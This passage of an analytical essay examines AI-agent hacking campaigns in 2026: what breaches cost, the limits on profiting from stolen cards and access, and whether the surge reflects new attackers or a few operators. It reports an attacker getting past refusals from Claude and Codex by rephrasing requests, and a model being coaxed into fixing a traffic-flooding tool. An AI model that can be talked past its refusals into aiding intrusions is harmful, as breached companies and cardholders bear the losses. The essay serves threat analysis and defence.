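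The other campaigns against shops and payment companies produced data that was closer to something the operators could sell. Gambit's operator took at least 600,000 unexpired cards for an estimated $12,000 to $18,000 of AI usage, or two to three cents per card. In the SOCRadar case, the AI bill for all 26 targets was about $78. ThreatRoundup reports that 400,250 of the 737,793 stolen cards had not expired and that 184,965 came with the security code that many online shops ask for. The operator had arranged the data in the format that card-selling sites use, but SOCRadar had not seen it for sale.

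Stealing a card can therefore cost far less than even a very low selling price. Profit then depends on how many cards the operator can sell.

### Why selling may be the bottleneck

Florêncio and Herley studied this problem for bank passwords. A thief with a stolen password can order a transfer, but the bank can reverse it when the customer complains. In *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012), they point out that US rules entitle consumers to get their money back after such thefts, and that emptying an account irreversibly is extremely hard.

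Thieves get around this with mules, people who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Many don't know they are helping a thief. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule bears the loss. Herley says a mule can be used for one or two transfers before payments start to bounce.

The number of mules limits how much thieves can steal, so extra passwords don't help. In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley use this to explain why stolen passwords sold so cheaply: there were too many of them for the available mules. If thieves have enough mules to empty 1,000 accounts a month and hackers offer them 10,000 passwords, 9,000 go unused. Finding another 10,000 at lower cost would mainly lower the price of passwords.

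Access to a computer can be worth little for the same reason. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 for a thousand infected machines in developed countries, or at most 18 cents each. At that price, an attacker who spent $50 on a breach would lose nearly all of it. But those are old prices for ordinary people's computers, and access to a shop is worth more.

Card data and shop access could run into a similar limit. A card buyer has to get goods or money out of each card before the bank blocks it, and a buyer of access has to commit another crime to profit from it. If agents make supply grow much faster than the number of people who can use the cards and access, prices should fall, and sellers will struggle to sell the worst of what they have. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the mule studies are more than a decade old and concern a different kind of theft.

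Extortion avoids part of the problem, because the victim pays the attacker directly. Carlini and colleagues note that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is relatively cheap to turn into money and has an established market for ready-made tools. The attacker still needs something the victim will pay to get back or keep secret. A shop's order system might qualify, but a standalone product support site probably wouldn't.

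Agents may also reduce the cost of making money from stolen data. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords, card numbers and other secrets. The models found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, with fewer false positives. The search cost $60 to $100 with the models and $1.50 with the conventional tool. The researchers calculated that the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents or a card number more than $4.48. Models have become cheaper since then, which lowers those thresholds, but a glut of stolen cards would also lower the value of each card.

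Sorting data is only part of the work, and the September records suggest that people still did some of the rest. The operator in those records typed several prompts about what to do after a break-in, and in one asked whether some planted code looked too conspicuous.

The October agents recorded about 33 breaches a week. If turning each one into money takes an hour, one operator can keep up. If it takes a full working day, the operator can handle five a week, and the other 28 will go unused until somebody buys the access or the breached company finds the intruder.

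## How many more attackers can afford this

To run a campaign like October's, a person needs money, enough skill, access to a capable model and the willingness to commit the crime. The $5,000 estimate covers only the money. The number of new attackers a low price adds depends on how many people lacked only the money.

As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people are willing to break into company websites for profit. Of these, 90% can raise the money, 90% can get a capable model and 2% have the skill, and the three are independent. Then 1,620 people can run a campaign. If the attacks became free, that number would rise 11% to 1,800. If agents instead raised the share with enough skill from 2% to 20%, it would rise to 16,200. Nobody knows the real shares, but if skill is much scarcer than money, agents enable far more attackers by replacing skill than by lowering costs.

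### Whether money held people back

At October's average success rate, a beginner would need about $146, not $5,000, for a 95% chance of at least one breach. The operator didn't need the full $5,000 in advance either, since spending averaged about $240 a day. Even $146 is a serious expense in a poor country, but it can't have stopped many people in rich countries who wanted to attack websites this way.

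Before agents, a hacker with no money could still work alone, spending only time. Few criminals would have hired professionals to attack 1,200 sites, which would have cost $2.4 million at the flat fee in Lin and colleagues' university test. They attacked fewer sites instead. So money mostly limited the size of a campaign, and cheap agents have raised that limit.

The security company CrowdStrike came to a similar view after studying four attackers who used agents, two with elaborate harnesses and two with simple ones. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that the attackers with simple harnesses still got into numerous organisations. CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to scaling up such a campaign is the token budget, not the engineering. At October's cost per attempt, $500 pays for attempts on about 120 sites and $50,000 for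 about 12,000, if the attacker can find that many suitable shops.

Some attackers avoid paying for AI by stealing from other people's accounts. Forlini describes an October attack on OpenCode, an AI coding platform, in which intruders broke into users' accounts and spent their money, as much as $1,700 in some cases. Three accounts like that would cover the October campaign's entire AI bill, if the intruders could spend the money on tokens for further attacks.

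Access to models is a weak barrier too. Jessica Ji, the Georgetown analyst, told Forlini that attackers can use open-weight models that are similar in ability to the best closed ones and cost less, though they may take more work to set up.

Willingness is harder to assess. Cheaper tokens raise the expected profit, which might tempt a few law-abiding programmers into crime, and handing the break-in to a machine might make it feel less like a crime. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to increase the scale of their attacks. That judgement is about people who are already hostile, so it doesn't settle how many others might join them.

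### What agents supply of a large team

A well-resourced attacker, such as an intelligence agency or an established criminal group, has the persistence and staff of a large team. Agents give a single person some of this. The hundred or so successful intrusions in October took about 2,300 hours in total, equivalent to 19 people working 40 hours a week for three weeks. That excludes the time spent on more than a thousand failures. An expert might have needed fewer hours, but could not have worked on several intrusions at once.

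Agents also have a range of skills. A criminal team might need one member who writes programs and another who knows databases, but a single model can do both passably. A harness such as Cairn handles some of the coordination through its shared record.

The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers an analysis of three campaigns by the security firm TrendAI. One person can run 44 agents, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people involved.

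Agents have not made attackers much more disciplined. A well-resourced team usually tries to stay hidden, whereas the NCSC finds that attacks run through current harnesses are noisy and easy to detect. The October operator left control panels publicly accessible. Agents also don't provide a network of buyers or people to move stolen money. An operator whose agents do the work of 19 people at the break-in stage may still have to sell what they found without help.

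### Evidence that agents replace skill

In June 2026, researchers at OALABS described an attacker who seems to have breached at least 14 companies with little skill. The attacker had copied two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, onto a hacked server. The server's owner discovered this, saved the attacker's entire working folder and passed it to the researchers, who recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions.

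Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes many of the prompts as vague. The attacker would tell Claude to look over a target, then leave it to find the weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. Claude flagged only nine policy violations across all the sessions and Codex flagged one, mostly when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. The attacker could usually get around these objections by rephrasing the request.

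The same attacker asked Claude to edit a CV that gave the attacker's full name, and later confirmed a home internet address to Claude. These mistakes support the researchers' view that the attacker was not an expert. They are also why the case is public. A more careful attacker would have left fewer logs, so recovered sessions probably over-represent less competent attackers.

The attacker ran more than 1,000 sessions for 14 companies, or over 70 per company. The attacker lacked skill but put in more time than most people with a passing interest in hacking would. The logs contain no sign that the attacker earned any money from this. If beginners can breach companies but can't profit from it, many may try it and give up, which would keep the number active at any one time small.

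CrowdStrike warned in October that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous over the following 12 months. It found that simple harnesses were enough to breach many organisations, which supports the warning, but the finding comes from a small sample of four attackers. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could contribute and how much harm could follow. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

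Skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score, at 0.28 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8% of the variation in the other parts of the score (0.28 squared). Guru and colleagues also saw more low- and mid-skilled users asking for help with live operations, whereas earlier ones had mostly asked for help with preparation.

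This doesn't prove that skill no longer matters. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so it may have mistaken an expert who trusted the agent and typed short instructions for a beginner. The score reflects what people asked for and what harm was possible, so a high score doesn't mean the attack worked.

The study can't show how many attackers there are, either. One person can hold several accounts, and Guru and colleagues chose these 832 banned accounts from a larger set because the accounts had enough detail to classify. They write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the rise from 33% to 56% is a change in the mix of accounts. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

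### Where human skill still mattered

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, studied a collection of attackers' prompt logs and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that a person's existing skill largely determines what they can do with AI. Beginners got tools that technically worked but did little and were hard to improve, while experts built capabilities that Talos considered astonishing.

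In one of its cases, a person who understood little about programming had a model build a tool for flooding other computters with traffic. The model produced a basic version but then began to object, and the person had to keep persuading it to fix the faults. Another user ran a bulk-mail system that a model had built, and a substantial share of the sessions was spent fixing problems caused by the model's earlier changes.

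Talos and Anthropic were partly measuring different things. Anthropic's scores reflect the help people ask for, and a beginner can ask for the same help as an expert. Talos saw that the beginner can still end up with a worse result. Many of Talos's examples also involve people building their own software, whereas the October operator could download a free, working harness and rely on the skill of whoever wrote it. The NCSC has named five others besides Cairn.

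The security company Deepwatch describes an operator known as knaithe, whose agents ran on a DeepSeek model in Hermes, the harness also used in the September campaign. The agents failed against one type of system, chose another without help, and got stuck when it required a login. The operator then attacked other systems by hand and stole data, which a beginner could not have done.

But a beginner could have moved on to another target. That is roughly what happened in October, when most attempts failed. Attacking in bulk reduces the need for skill, because the operator doesn't have to fix any particular failed attempt.

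Fagerland told Satter that the agents' best work was "not script kiddie stuff". A script kiddie is a beginner who runs tools that other people wrote. The remark is about the techniques, so it is evidence of the agents' skill but little evidence of the operator's. If the agents devised the attack themselves, a beginner could have been in charge of them. The automated system that supplied the list of shops suggests the operator had some competence, unless an agent built that too.

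### What the autumn counts measure

Several organisations reported a surge in AI-assisted hacking in autumn 2026. None of them counted attackers.

In a 24 November blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency links the rise to free harnesses, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports no number for the rise.

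The finding covers attacks that use AI, which can become more common without any increase in attacks overall. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. The increase may have become clear only later in November, or attackers may have been using agents for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand.

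Japan's numbers are more precise. Companies there must report leaks of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 830 reports for 1 to 16 October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September. The daily rate in early October was about five times September's and roughly eight times the spring rate.

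Companies file these reports, and one attack can lead to many of them. On 13 November, an attack on KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to data breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of those companies filed a report, that attack alone would produce more than the 2,094 reports the commission received from April to mid-October. In a survey by MM Research Institute, breaches at cloud providers of this sort rose from fewer than ten a month before the autumn to 52 in November.

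The reports also go by the date of discovery, so an intrusion found in October may have begun earlier. Companies that read about a wave of attacks may look harder and find more intrusions. *Double Trouble* attributes many of the breaches to AI tools, but the commission's totals include every kind of unauthorised access.

On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. The bureau named no one responsible and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

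*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI published 102 internet addresses connected with the attacks. ARTEX is another attack harness. An internet address identifies a machine or a connection, and one operator can use many. The 102 addresses would mean about seven operators if each had 14 machines, one for each panel in the October cluster, or 102 operators if each had one machine.

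The security company Bitsight's October findings describe criminals discussing how to use autonomous tools. Claims Journal cites these findings as a sign that agents are becoming a staple of the criminal underground. Such discussions show interest, but some of the people posting will never attack anyone, and a successful operator may have no reason to post.

| Evidence | What it counts | Why the number of attackers could differ |
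|---|---|---|
| The NCSC's marked rise since September | Attacks | One operator can attack more than a thousand sites |
| 830 reports in Japan in 16 days | Company reports of breaches | One attack on a provider can affect thousands of companies |
| The FBI's warning and 102 addresses | Campaigns and machines | One operator can use many machines |
| Bitsight's forum discussions | Talk | Many who talk never attack, and some attackers never talk |

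### New entrants or a few prolific operators

The same surge could come from many newcomers or from a few people who each do much more than before. The October operator recorded about 33 breaches a week. Suppose an ordinary hacker working by hand manages one a week. Even with no new hackers, the total number of breaches would double if 3% of hackers switched to agents and matched the October operator. If one in eight switched, the total would rise fivefold, which is the size of Japan's jump from September to October.

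At September's rate, Japanese companies would have filed about 160 reports in the first 16 days of October, so the surge added roughly 670. The October operator breached about 76 companies in an average 16 days. Nine operators working at that pace only in Japan could therefore account for the whole increase, if every breach led to one report. Fewer would be needed if some attacks hit shared providers.

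NorForge's search for open Cairn panels is the closest thing to a count of operators. Of the 20-odd panels that looked malicious, 14 belonged to one cluster. If all the others had separate owners, there would be around ten operators. There may be fewer, because Snorre Fagerland reports that much of the activity falls into a handful of clusters. New panels kept appearing during the search, but many of them belonged to operators NorForge had already seen.

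Published cases are similarly concentrated. Seven AI-assisted campaigns with known victim counts breached about 164 organisations: 100 in the October campaign, 27 in September's by Gambit's count (25 according to Claims Journal), 14 in the OALABS case, 10 in Unit 42's Cairn case and 13 in three smaller ones. The October operator accounts for about 60% of them, or 77% if the same person also ran the September campaign. These shares are only a rough guide, because the campaigns lasted for different lengths of time and became public mostly through the attackers' own mistakes.

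The operator with 14 open panels probably never bothered with passwords. If carelessness is a habit like that, and is equally common among large and small operators, Fagerland's search for open panels gives a fair picture of how concentrated the activity is, though not of how many careful operators there are. The search would make large operators look more important than they are if each panel instead had a 10% chance of being left open by accident. It would then have a 77% chance of finding an operator with 14 panels but only a 10% chance of finding an operator with one, so it would miss about nine small operators for each one it found. But a person with 14 open panels would then typically have about 140 in all, which is hard to believe.

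Some users of these harnesses were certainly hackers already. Martin reports that the FBI had linked ARTEX to state-sponsored groups as well as criminals. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that AI helped overseas hackers past a language that used to make Japanese companies difficult targets. If so, part of Japan's surge came from experienced attackers who began targeting Japan. This doesn't explain the timing very well, because language models had handled Japanese competently for years before October 2026.

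The case for many new entrants rests mainly on the OALABS attacker, CrowdStrike's forecast and the low-skilled users in Anthropic's data. These are good evidence that newcomers can carry out such attacks, but only weakly suggest that many already have. The counts from autumn 2026 seem to fit a few prolific operators better than many new ones. That could change quickly, since the harnesses are free and newcomers may need some months to learn to use them.

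Nobody outside the October campaign knows whether its operator had ten years of experience or had never hacked anything before that summer. If agents enabled a beginner to breach a hundred companies in three weeks, a handful of new entrants would be enough to cause a surge in breaches.

Repeating NorForge's search every month and grouping the panels by operator each time would help distinguish between the two explanations. A growing number of unrelated clusters would point to new entrants, whereas more projects per cluster would suggest that existing operators were scaling up. The search would still miss anyone who used a password or a different harness.

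### What ordinary security would have stopped

The NCSC believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. None of the weaknesses attackers exploited was new, and the agency says the agents' tools don't let a typical attacker do anything that was impossible for them before. But agents search cheaply, quickly and exhaustively, so a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes.

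The NCSC's judgement fits the low-cost campaigns in general better than it fits the one attack that impressed Fagerland. Because it covers many incidents, it is a better guide than Fagerland's example to what most companies face.

Good security practice should deter beginners before it deters experts. If shops fix their common weaknesses, agents will get stuck more often, as knaithe's did, and an operator who can't take over by hand will have to make more attempts and pay more for each breach. Current harnesses are noisy, so a company that monitors its systems has a fair chance of noticing an attack before it succeeds. The NCSC warns that this may not last if future harnesses are designed for stealth.

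Keeping software up to date is also becoming more work. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said in November that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many web servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. A small shop with no security staff has to install those fixes before an agent finds its unpatched site. Installing every update on their own systems would not have protected the 2,200 companies affected by the attack on KARTE, because the attackers got in through a supplier.
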